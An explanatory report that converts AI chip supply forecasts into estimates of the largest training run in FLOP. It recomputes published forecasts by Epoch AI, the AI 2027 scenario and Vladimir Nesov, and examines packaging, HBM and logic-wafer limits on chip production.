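# Converting AI chip supply forecasts into estimates of the largest training run

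## The quantities that link chip supply to a training run

A training run is the long computation in which thousands of connected AI chips adjust the billions of numbers inside an untrained model until it works well. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so people forecasting AI progress have reason to estimate how large the biggest run could be in a given year. Developers rarely publish the size of the training runs for their newest models, but more public information is available about chip supply, including company accounts, factory plans and sales estimates. Forecasters therefore often start with the world's total supply of AI chips, then estimate how many one developer has, how many of those it uses for a single run, and how much computation those chips perform during the run.

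An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia sells most of the world's supply, as graphics processors (GPUs). Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

### What a run consists of and how to measure it

A training run for a large language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

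A published total can cover one stage of training or both, and several later models can be built from one pretrained model, so counting runs requires a rule for what counts as one. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on computing in AI, counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

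Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP counts the total operations in a run, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip performs them. Analysts write these totals in powers of ten, so 1e27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros.

FLOP measures the size of a training run better than a chip count, which ignores how long the chips run. A developer can get the same amount of training from 10,000 chips in 100 days as from 20,000 chips in 50 days, if the chips work together equally efficiently in both cases, but a chip count would make the shorter run look twice as large. Money and electricity are misleading measures too, because better chips do the same arithmetic with less of both. Epoch AI also calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's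 capabilities, which are what most people care about.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the limits to scaling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays New York Times figures for OpenAI's GPT models, from 18 quintillion operations (1.8e19) for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly an octillion (1e27) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

### From the world's chips to one run

The first step is to express chip supply in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), because chips differ in speed. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. These ratios are based on the chips' specifications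 and can differ from their relative performance in practice.

With that unit, the whole conversion fits on one line:

**run compute (FLOP) = operating stock (H100e) × developer share × run fraction × rated FLOP/s per H100e × utilization × seconds**

The *operating stock* is all the AI computing power installed and running on a given date. It is smaller than the total sold because chips take weeks or months to go from delivery to first use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes three months.

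The *developer share* is the fraction of that stock that one AI developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, by the same estimate.

No developer uses all its chips for one training run. Developers also use them to serve customers, test ideas and train smaller models. The *run fraction* is the share of a developer's computing power that its largest run uses while the run lasts. A run that uses 20% of a developer's chips for 90 days uses only about 5% of the computing that all the developer's chips could do in a year, so confusing the two percentages would throw an estimate off by a factor of four.

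The remaining terms convert a number of chips into the amount of arithmetic in a training run. An H100 has a *rated speed* of about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Chips in a training run never reach their rated speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. *Utilization* is the useful training arithmetic they do divided by what they could have done at their rated speed. Multiplying the number of chips by rated speed, utilization and the length of the run in seconds gives the run's total FLOP.

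Round numbers show how it works:

| Quantity | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating stock | 16 million H100e | 16 million H100e |
| Developer share | 10% | 1.6 million H100e |
| Run fraction | 20% | 320,000 H100e |
| Rated speed | 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e | 3.2e20 FLOP/s |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.28e20 FLOP/s |
| Run length | 90 days (7.8 million seconds) | about 1e27 FLOP |

The estimate matches the figure for GPT-6 Astra, but this is weak evidence for the method because a run fraction of 10% or 40% would have looked just as reasonable and would have halved or doubled the result.

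The last three links are easier to check because the details of a few runs are public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and the run used 4e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's scaling analysis. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, those chips could have done about 1e26 FLOP in that time. Utilization was therefore about 40%, which gives some support to the value in the table. This check does not test the stock, the share or the run fraction.

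The number of chips in a run also cannot exceed the size of the largest cluster the developer can use. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one run, which they must be because they exchange results constantly. The estimated number of chips in the run is therefore the product of stock, share and run fraction, or the size of the largest usable cluster if that is smaller.

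The example's 320,000 H100e fit in the largest single site, which held about 470,000 H100e in December 2025 and 760,000 by late May 2026, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centers. If a developer had wanted to use 600,000 H100e for a run in December 2025, confining it to that site would have reduced the run from 1.9e27 to 1.5e27 FLOP. Linking several sites could raise the limit, so the relevant figure is the size of the largest usable cluster rather than the largest building.

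The date at which the chip stock is measured matters because the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, which means it grew by about 30% over a 90-day run. The natural choice is the start of the run, when the developer commits its chips, so a model released in the middle of a year may need to be matched with the stock from the previous winter. The 16 million figure goes out of date quickly for the same reason. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

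### Who uses these estimates

Scenario writers need these quantities to keep a story physically possible. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers the computing side of AI 2027, a narrative scenario of rapid AI progress. It projects the global stock of AI chips to the end of 2027, then the leading company's share of it, then how that company would divide its chips among training, experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. The training runs in the story are based on those projections.

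Governments, by contrast, want to know how soon a training compute threshold written into law will cover many models and not just a few. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and a run like the one in the table would use a hundred times that much. In its 2025 report on thresholds, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2030 gave 61 and 528. The scenarios differ in three inputs, one of which is how much developers invest in the largest run. Epoch AI calculated the size of that run by multiplying the money spent on hardware by the FLOP/s that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It considered chip supply only as a reason for investment to slow.

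Epoch AI's scaling analysis examined whether electric power, chip production, training data or the delays that build up as chips wait on one another could stop the growth in training compute by 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP will probably be possible by then, with power the most likely constraint, followed by chip production.

That conclusion concerns what is technically feasible, and Epoch AI left open whether developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed. A feasibility estimate gives the largest run that the supply of chips, power and data would permit, while a forecast of the run a developer will actually carry out must also account for money, rival uses of the same chips, and whether the developer thinks a bigger run is worthwhile.

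Most of the difference comes from two terms in the formula, the developer share and the run fraction. Epoch AI's scaling analysis assumed that a company could use 10% to 40% of the existing supply for a run. The worked example assigns 10% × 20%, or 2%, of the world's stock to one run. With everything else equal, including chip production, the two approaches differ by a factor of 5 to 20.

Actual runs can fall well below what a developer's chips would allow. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025. With the run fraction, utilization and run length in the table, a million H100e would support a run of about 6e26 FLOP. But according to a statement by Anthropic relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for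 the company's largest models, which matter for estimating the largest run, to have used more. Still, a forecaster who assumed that the typical run was as large as the feasible one would have overestimated it by a factor of six or more.

### Comparing the error of different steps

The steps have different units, so it is hard to compare an error of two million H100e in the stock with an error of ten percentage points in utilization. Because the formula is a product, each factor's proportional error determines how much it affects the result. A convenient measure of this uncertainty is the interval ratio, which is the upper end of a 90% interval divided by its lower end. (A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.) A ratio of 1 would mean certainty, and a ratio of 4 means the estimator is unsure by about a factor of two in either direction.

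Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The interval ratio, which is the upper end divided by the lower, is about 1.75. That is narrow for the field because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, so the remaining work was mainly to convert power into chips. For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, outsiders have to guess how Google splits its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of around 1 million to 2.5 million H100e for the laboratory, a ratio of 2.5. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales data have a ratio of roughly 2.

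The ratio between the ends of the interval passes through the formula unchanged. Replacing the first two factors in the table with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, and keeping the rest, gives a run of 1.1e27 FLOP. The ends of the interval give 7.8e26 and 1.4e27, which are again a factor of 1.75 apart. When several factors are uncertain, the total interval widens by an amount that depends on whether their errors are correlated. The ratio measures only the stated uncertainty, so a narrow interval around the wrong value still has a low ratio.

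## Three published forecasts, worked from supply to run size

Published forecasts use different values in the formula, and some start partway through it. Epoch AI's 2024 scaling analysis and Dean's 2025 forecast for AI 2027 both begin with chip production. The 2026 forecast by Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of AI computing on the forum LessWrong, begins with the electric power of one developer's data centers. Anyone can recompute all three from their stated inputs, and doing so settles what Epoch AI's best-known chip count refers to and which utilization Dean used.

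### Epoch AI: what chip production would allow by 2030

Epoch AI starts with how many chips factories can make. An AI chip has a processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. A step called packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages most AI chips with a process called CoWoS. CoWoS capacity had been growing by 30% to 100% a year, and HBM output looked set to grow at a similar pace, so Epoch AI projected that die production would rise by 30% to 100% a year through 2030. It also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year.

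Suppose factories made 2 million H100e in 2024, the top of Epoch AI's range for H100 shipments that year, and die production then grew by 60% a year. With the gain in speed, output in H100e would grow 2.3-fold a year. Cumulative production would reach about 230 million H100e by the end of 2029 and 530 million by the end of 2030.

The next step is to estimate one developer's share of that total. Epoch AI's best guess for the largest owner, Google, was 33% of the world's AI chips, within a range of 10% to 40%. It then assumed that 80% of the lab's computing power would go to training, because labs should use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. If training compute quadruples every year, serving last year's models takes one unit of compute for every four used to train new ones. Multiplying 33% by 80% gives 26% of the world's stock for the largest run, with a range of 16% to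 40%. Taking 26% of the cumulative production above gives 60 million to 140 million H100e, a range that includes Epoch AI's published median of 100 million.

Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months. Its worked examples use 8-bit arithmetic, at 2e15 FLOP/s per H100e, and 40% utilization. With those values the median run is:

**100 million H100e × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 4.3 months ≈ 9e29 FLOP**

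The 4.3-month run length is inferred from the published number of chips and the published 9e29 FLOP. It lies near the middle of the two-to-nine-month range on a logarithmic scale. The forecast's 80% intervals are 20 million to 400 million H100e and 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. A 90% interval for FLOP would be wider than this 50-fold spread.

Epoch AI uses the figure of 100 million H100e in two senses. In its discussion of current production, the figure means global output. Epoch AI works backward from a training run of 2e29 FLOP, the size that fourfold yearly growth would reach by 2030. Such a run needs 16 million H100e for six months, which Epoch AI rounds up to almost 20 million. If one lab can get at most about 20% of production, the world has to make close to 100 million.

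In the summary and the discussion of the model's results, 100 million H100e is the amount available for one developer's training, after subtracting the chips that rival labs hold and those used to serve customers. The world's stock would then be about 385 million H100e. The FLOP totals support this reading. If 100 million were the global figure and one lab trained on 20 million of them for 4.3 months, the total would be 1.8e29 FLOP, not 9e29. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips produced by 2030 could do between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 9e30, and using 26% of it for 4.3 months gives about 8e29, close to the 9e29 total.

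*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites Epoch AI's chip projection as 100 million H100e available for one training run and pairs it with a run of 2e29 FLOP. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that many chips would finish such a run in about a month. The 2e29 figure is lower than chip supply alone would allow because it is Epoch AI's overall conclusion, in which power is the tighter limit.

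A 2e29 FLOP run needs 16 million H100e. Epoch AI expected chips to be about eight times as fast by 2030, so the run would need 2 million 2030 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also projects 2 million chips, by extrapolating the growth of the largest AI supercomputers to June 2030.

Epoch AI has since revisited several of the factors:

- **Share.** By Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Replacing the 33% with OpenAI's 10% to 15% would cut the run by more than half. The older range is still in circulation, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 10% to 40% as the share that one AI company owns.
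- **Run length.** Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. A run of 8.6 months would double the FLOP from the same chips.
- **Growth of the stock.** Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds a year to the time needed to build the next one. Labs could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger fraction of what they have.

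Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, another follow-up, again found that training compute could keep growing at its current rate until 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

### AI 2027: a run for each model in the story

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35, and making more of them contributes 1.65. As in Epoch AI's analysis, packaging and HBM limit production. Dean expected the capacity of both to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

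The scenario follows a fictional leading company whose models are named Agent-0 to Agent-4. Its share of the world's stock roughly triples over the period. The fraction of its computing power used for training starts at 40% and falls to 20% during 2027, as the company shifts chips to research experiments. The table gives Dean's factors and published run sizes. The last column recomputes each run at 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e (16-bit arithmetic) and 30% utilization, counting the first and last months in full.

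| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Share | Run fraction | Published FLOP | Recomputed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 1.5e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 4.1e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 1.8e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | +1e28 | 1.1e28 |
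| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | +1e28 | 1.1e28 |

For Agent-1, 18 million × 9% × 40% comes to about 650,000 H100e. At 1e15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilization, they do 1.9e20 useful FLOP per second, or 4.1e27 FLOP over eight months.

The 30% comes from Dean's table of how the company divides its computing power. The caption of a chart showing the growth of that computing power gives 40%, which would raise Agent-1 to 5.5e27 and Agent-2 to 2.4e28. In every row, 30% fits the published run sizes better than 40% does. A note in the same document gives separate figures of 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In 2025, when Dean expected training to be split evenly between the two, the weighted average would be 27.5%, close to 30%. By 2027 post-training makes up at least 90% of training, and the average drops to about 21%. On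 that basis Agent-3 and Agent-4 would add around 8e27 each rather than 1e28.

The plus signs mark training added to an existing model. Dean expected no large pretraining run in 2027. The company instead keeps training the big model it made in 2026, so Agent-4's training totals about 4e28 FLOP, while the largest entry for a single period is 2e28 FLOP, for Agent-2.

Also, the run fraction covers all the company's training in the period, not just one run. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 1e27 FLOP for training in 2024, but that its largest pretraining run took about 3e26, using 100,000 H100s over four months. For 2025, the even split between stages would leave about 2e27 of Agent-1's 4e27 FLOP for pretraining.

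The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since lowered its supply forecast. Its 2025 forecast implied 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing worldwide by 2030, according to the *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a separate scenario that builds on the group's projections. A draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the group's newer figure as 300 GW, about 30% lower. Europe 2031 forecasts that yearly growth will slow from a factor of about 2.2 now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. The 435 GW and 300 GW totals are for 2030, three years after the last run in Dean's table, so they do not by themselves change any of its rows.

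### Nesov: from a developer's gigawatts to a run

Nesov's 2026 estimates skip the first two terms of the formula. They begin with the power available to one leading developer, which Nesov put at 1 to 2 GW at the end of 2025. About 300 megawatts of that would go to pretraining the largest model of 2026, enough for 200,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. Nesov assumed 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and three months of training:

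**200,000 H100s × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 3 months ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP**

For later years the power has to be converted into newer chips. A rack of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, holds 144 processor dies and draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, plus perhaps a tenth more for networking. One gigawatt therefore runs between 730,000 and 930,000 dies. Each die does 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 800,000 of them produce about 6e27 FLOP in three months. The same steps, with Nvidia's Rubin and Feynman generations taking over from Blackwell, give the rest of the series:

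| Model year | Developer's power at the end of the previous year | Power for the run | Dies in the run | Run FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 200,000 (H100) | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 800,000 (Blackwell) | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2.4 million (Blackwell) | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 2.9 million (Rubin) | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 4.1 million (Rubin) | 1e29 |
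| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 5 million (Feynman) | 2.2e29 |

The largest proportional increases in power come early, but the run also quadruples in size between 2028 and 2029, when power rises by only two-thirds. It grows faster than power because it moves to Rubin, which does 8-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast per die as Blackwell. In several of these years, the run uses an older chip generation than the newest on sale, because Nesov expected developers to want the newest systems for serving their largest models.

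The power figures are less certain than the arithmetic based on them. Nesov inferred the 3 to 4 GW for the end of 2026 from several indirect clues. A published estimate that Anthropic would have 5 or 6 GW by then is higher because it includes the computing that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's models, which Nesov left out as less relevant to training. The rows from 2028 on also depend on world supply, because Nesov scaled the developer's power to a forecast of global AI computing by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

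Nesov's near-term forecast has fallen. In a 2025 discussion of Dean's forecast, Nesov allowed that a single run in late 2026 might use as much as 2 GW, or at most 1e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That was an upper bound, not a central estimate, but it is almost eight times the 1.3e27 FLOP in the later series.

### Where the forecasts differ most

The table pairs forecasts for similar dates because computing power grows so fast that most of the difference between a run in 2026 and one in 2030 would come from four years of growth. Values marked with an asterisk are calculated from the forecaster's other numbers.

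| Factor | Dean, Agent-1 (2025–26) | Nesov, 2026 model | Epoch AI, 2030 median | Nesov, 2030 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million H100e | not used | 385 million H100e* | not used |
| Developer share | 9% | not used | 33% | not used |
| Developer's computing power | 1.6 million H100e* | 1–2 GW | 125 million H100e* | 28 GW |
| Run fraction | 40% | 15–30%* | 80% | 25%* |
| H100e in the run | 650,000* | 200,000 | 100 million | 18 million* |
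| FLOP/s per H100e | 1e15 (16-bit) | 2e15 (8-bit) | 2e15 (8-bit) | 2e15 (8-bit) |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Run length | 8 months | 3 months | 4.3 months* | 3 months |
| Run FLOP | 4e27 | 1.3e27 | 9e29 | 1e29 |

For the earlier date, Dean's run is about three times as large as Nesov's because it uses more chips. The other differences cancel out, since Dean's run lasts 2.7 times as long but Nesov's chips do 2.7 times as much useful arithmetic per second, due to the 8-bit format and higher utilization. Some of the remaining gap comes from how the runs are defined, because Nesov counts only pretraining and Dean also counts post-training.

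For 2030, Epoch AI's median is about eight times Nesov's estimate. A longer run accounts for a factor of 1.4, and more chips account for a factor of 5.6. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the difference in chips comes from the run fraction. Epoch AI lets the largest run use all of a lab's training compute, which is 80% of its total compute, whereas Nesov's run uses a quarter of the developer's power.

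The table has no year with runs from both Epoch AI and Dean, but Epoch AI also estimated the training run that 2024's chips could support. A lab with a quarter of that year's 2 million H100s could reach 6e27 FLOP in six months of training. Dean's Agent-0, which starts training in October 2024, reaches 1e27 FLOP.

The two forecasts that start from production, Epoch AI's and Dean's, have nearly the same growth in supply. The middle of Epoch AI's range is a factor of about 2.3 a year in H100e, and Dean's figure is 2.25. The forecasts differ most in the share of supply that goes into one run. Epoch AI multiplies 33% by 80%, which puts 26% of the world's stock into it, while the share in Dean's table is never above 5%. Nesov's 200,000 H100s would be little more than 1% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Some of this twentyfold spread arises because Epoch AI was estimating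 what would be feasible. The next largest difference is run length, with a factor of four between Nesov's three months and the twelve that Dean gives Agent-2. The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic changes the result by a factor of two, and utilization changes it by only 1.3.

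## From packaging and memory capacity to finished chips

Epoch AI and Dean both started from packaging and memory because those inputs limited how many AI chips factories could make in 2024 and 2025. Converting capacity into a number of chips takes one line of arithmetic per input. It is harder to find out how much of each input a chip uses and to notice when a different input becomes scarce.

### Counting chips from each input

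TSMC makes processor dies on 300-millimeter silicon discs called wafers, using its most advanced processes, 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer. Wafers of processor dies are called logic wafers, as opposed to memory wafers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. CoWoS connects the dies and the memory through an interposer, a thin layer of wiring beneath them. Interposers are also made on 300-millimeter wafers, so analysts state packaging capacity in wafers per month.

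Every chip needs all three inputs, and extra memory cannot make up for a missing interposer. A forecaster therefore works out how many chips each input would allow and takes the smallest number. Rearranged to give chips, the formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* are:

**logic: chips = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip**

**packaging: chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield**

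**memory: chips = memory supply × packaging yield ÷ memory per chip**

Yield is the fraction of dies or packages that work. Die yields in the most advanced processes are usually 50% to 85%, and they fall as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package also wastes the die and memory attached to it. Epoch AI puts it at 95% to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that the yield was above 98% by May 2026, so further improvement can add very few chips.

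Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is a good example because it made up 63% of the AI chips the company sold at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers were available for chips produced in 2025. It calculates the number of packages per wafer by laying out a chip's dies and memory stacks, then counting how many interposers of that size fit on the wafer.

The B300 has two dies, each close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimeters. Four memory stacks, 11 millimeters square, sit on each side. That makes an interposer of about 55 by 52 millimeters, and 16 of them fit on a wafer. With a packaging yield of 95%:

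**580,000 to 625,000 wafers × 16 × 95% ≈ 8.8 million to 9.5 million B300s**

The table repeats the calculation for the other two inputs, again with a 95% packaging yield.

| Input | Supply for 2025 production | Used by one B300 | B300s the supply would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | 1/16 of a wafer | 8.8–9.5 million |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | 288 GB, or $3,500–4,300 | 7.0–8.7 million |
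| Logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | 2 dies, at about 60 per wafer | 46–85 million |

The memory row uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI applies to an older generation of HBM. Newer memory usually costs more, and a higher price would lower the count. The logic row covers die yields from 50% to 85%. It overstates how many chips AI could have had, because phone and computer makers use most of those wafers and the B300 cannot use the 3-nanometer ones.

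Memory gives the smallest number, though its gap from packaging is within the error of the inputs. Eight million B300s would equal 20 million H100e, at 2.5 H100e each. That is as much as the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. Actual production in 2025 was lower because factories made older, slower chips for much of the year.

### What limited production in 2025

Epoch AI's study of chip components found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A revision with quarterly data changed these figures to about 87%, 90% and 10%.

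Based on these shares, shortages of packaging and HBM would probably be the hardest to relieve. AI companies can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, who held most of them. But they have almost nobody to outbid for packaging or HBM, so making more chips requires more packaging and HBM factories.

A high share does not prove that an input was scarce, because AI designers would take most CoWoS output even in a glut, as it has few other uses. The quarterly figures are better evidence because they show how close the four designers came to using the entire supply. They took 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The limit therefore probably moved from packaging to memory during 2025.

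Several things raised memory use at once. The B300 carries 288 GB, compared with 80 GB for the H100, and Nvidia's spending on HBM almost tripled while the market doubled. US export controls also cut China's purchases from December 2024, which left more HBM for American designers.

To get these shares, Epoch AI estimated demand and supply separately. For demand, it multiplied the number of chips of each type, which it infers largely from company revenue, by the components each one needs. It also included chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, because those had already used memory and packaging. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and export controls had left another 600,000 to 700,000 of its H20s unsold.

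Epoch AI calculated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, about $20,000 for 3-nanometer, then scaling up for TSMC's roughly 90% share of world capacity. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end figures. The *AI Chip Components* database reports 90% intervals from 10,000 simulations in which the uncertain inputs vary independently. Epoch AI treats the annual totals as more reliable than the quarterly ones.

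Epoch AI's results agree fairly well with other estimates. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google's 2025 use, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, which is close to one outside estimate of 80,000 but below JP Morgan's 96,000, which may include chips for other companies.

Some of the agreement is less independent than it looks, because the year-end capacity figures come largely from the semiconductor site SemiWiki, and Epoch AI also compares its results for AMD and Google with SemiWiki's. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gives the SemiWiki series, which forecasts 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. Equipment makers later put 2025 capacity within that range, at 70,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's expansion.

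### Manufacturing lags and memory prices

A chip sold in December uses components made earlier in the year. Epoch AI's original study assumed that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be available by the time packaging starts. Chips produced in 2025 used logic wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025.

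The newer methodology uses 10 weeks for logic, counted from when TSMC ships the finished wafer. Epoch AI changed the starting point because its supply estimate comes from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC also records when wafers ship.

Lags matter because capacity grows fast. If packaging capacity grows by 80% a year, it was about 9% lower eight weeks ago than it is today. With an eight-week lag, multiplying a calendar year's packaging capacity by packages per wafer will therefore overstate that year's chip shipments by almost a tenth.

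Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because the best public figures are dollar totals for the whole market. Micron put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For individual quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, if a supplier had $4 billion of HBM revenue and half the market, the whole market would be $8 billion.

Converting dollars into chips means dividing by a price, so any error in the price produces an error in the number of chips. This method worked tolerably in 2025 but is riskier now that memory is getting much more expensive. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a review of old forecasts, estimates that revenue from the two main types of memory chip will rise from $230–240 billion in 2025 to $550–570 billion in 2026. SK hynix's operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026,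 *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Anyone who applied 2025 prices to 2026 revenue would count the price increases as extra memory. Gigabytes would be a better unit, but suppliers rarely publish their HBM output that way.

### Why wafer growth is not chip growth

Forecasters usually project CoWoS capacity from TSMC's construction plans and equipment orders. Eastmoney's report says capacity should pass 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 70,000 a year earlier, with a target of about 200,000 for 2027. Some in the industry expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. A more recent report, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), puts TSMC's planned capacity for 2028 at 260,000.

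If TSMC reaches its target, linear interpolation between the year-end figures gives about 1.2 million wafers for 2026 and 2 million for 2027. Investors' projections reported by TrendForce, a market research firm, are similar, at 1.3 million and 2 million. On these figures, packaging output would nearly double in 2026 and grow by roughly two-thirds in 2027.

The number of chips grows more slowly than the number of wafers, because each generation takes up more of the wafer. An H100 has one large die and room for three memory stacks on each side, so about 30 packages fit on a wafer, compared with 16 for the B300. But since a B300 equals 2.5 H100e, a wafer of B300s provides 40 H100e, a third more than a wafer of H100s, or about 10% more a year over the three years between the two chips. Dean's yearly factors of 1.35 for better chips and 1.2 for harder manufacturing imply a similar gain of 12.5%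 (1.35 ÷ 1.2).

A B300 has more memory than an H100 for the same computing power, with 115 GB of HBM per H100e compared with 80 GB. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore supports about 30% less computing power in a B300. Switching production from H100s to B300s raises total output in H100e when packaging is the limit but lowers it when memory is. A forecast that applies one growth rate to "chip production" does not account for this difference.

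Packages will keep getting bigger. The B300's interposer covers a little over three times the largest area that can be printed at once. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an October 2026 call that the company now mass-produces packages at five times that area and is developing versions at nine and fourteen times (transcribed in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Only about ten of the five-times packages fit on a wafer, so each would need 1.6 times the computing power of a B300 for the wafer to match a wafer of B300s.

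Designers can also change the amount of memory per chip. SK hynix confirmed on its October call that some customers are moving from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks to build more chips from a limited supply. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that the company expects larger memory dies to offset much of the reduction. If designers respond to scarcity by using less memory in each chip, a calculation that assumes fixed memory per chip will underestimate the number of chips.

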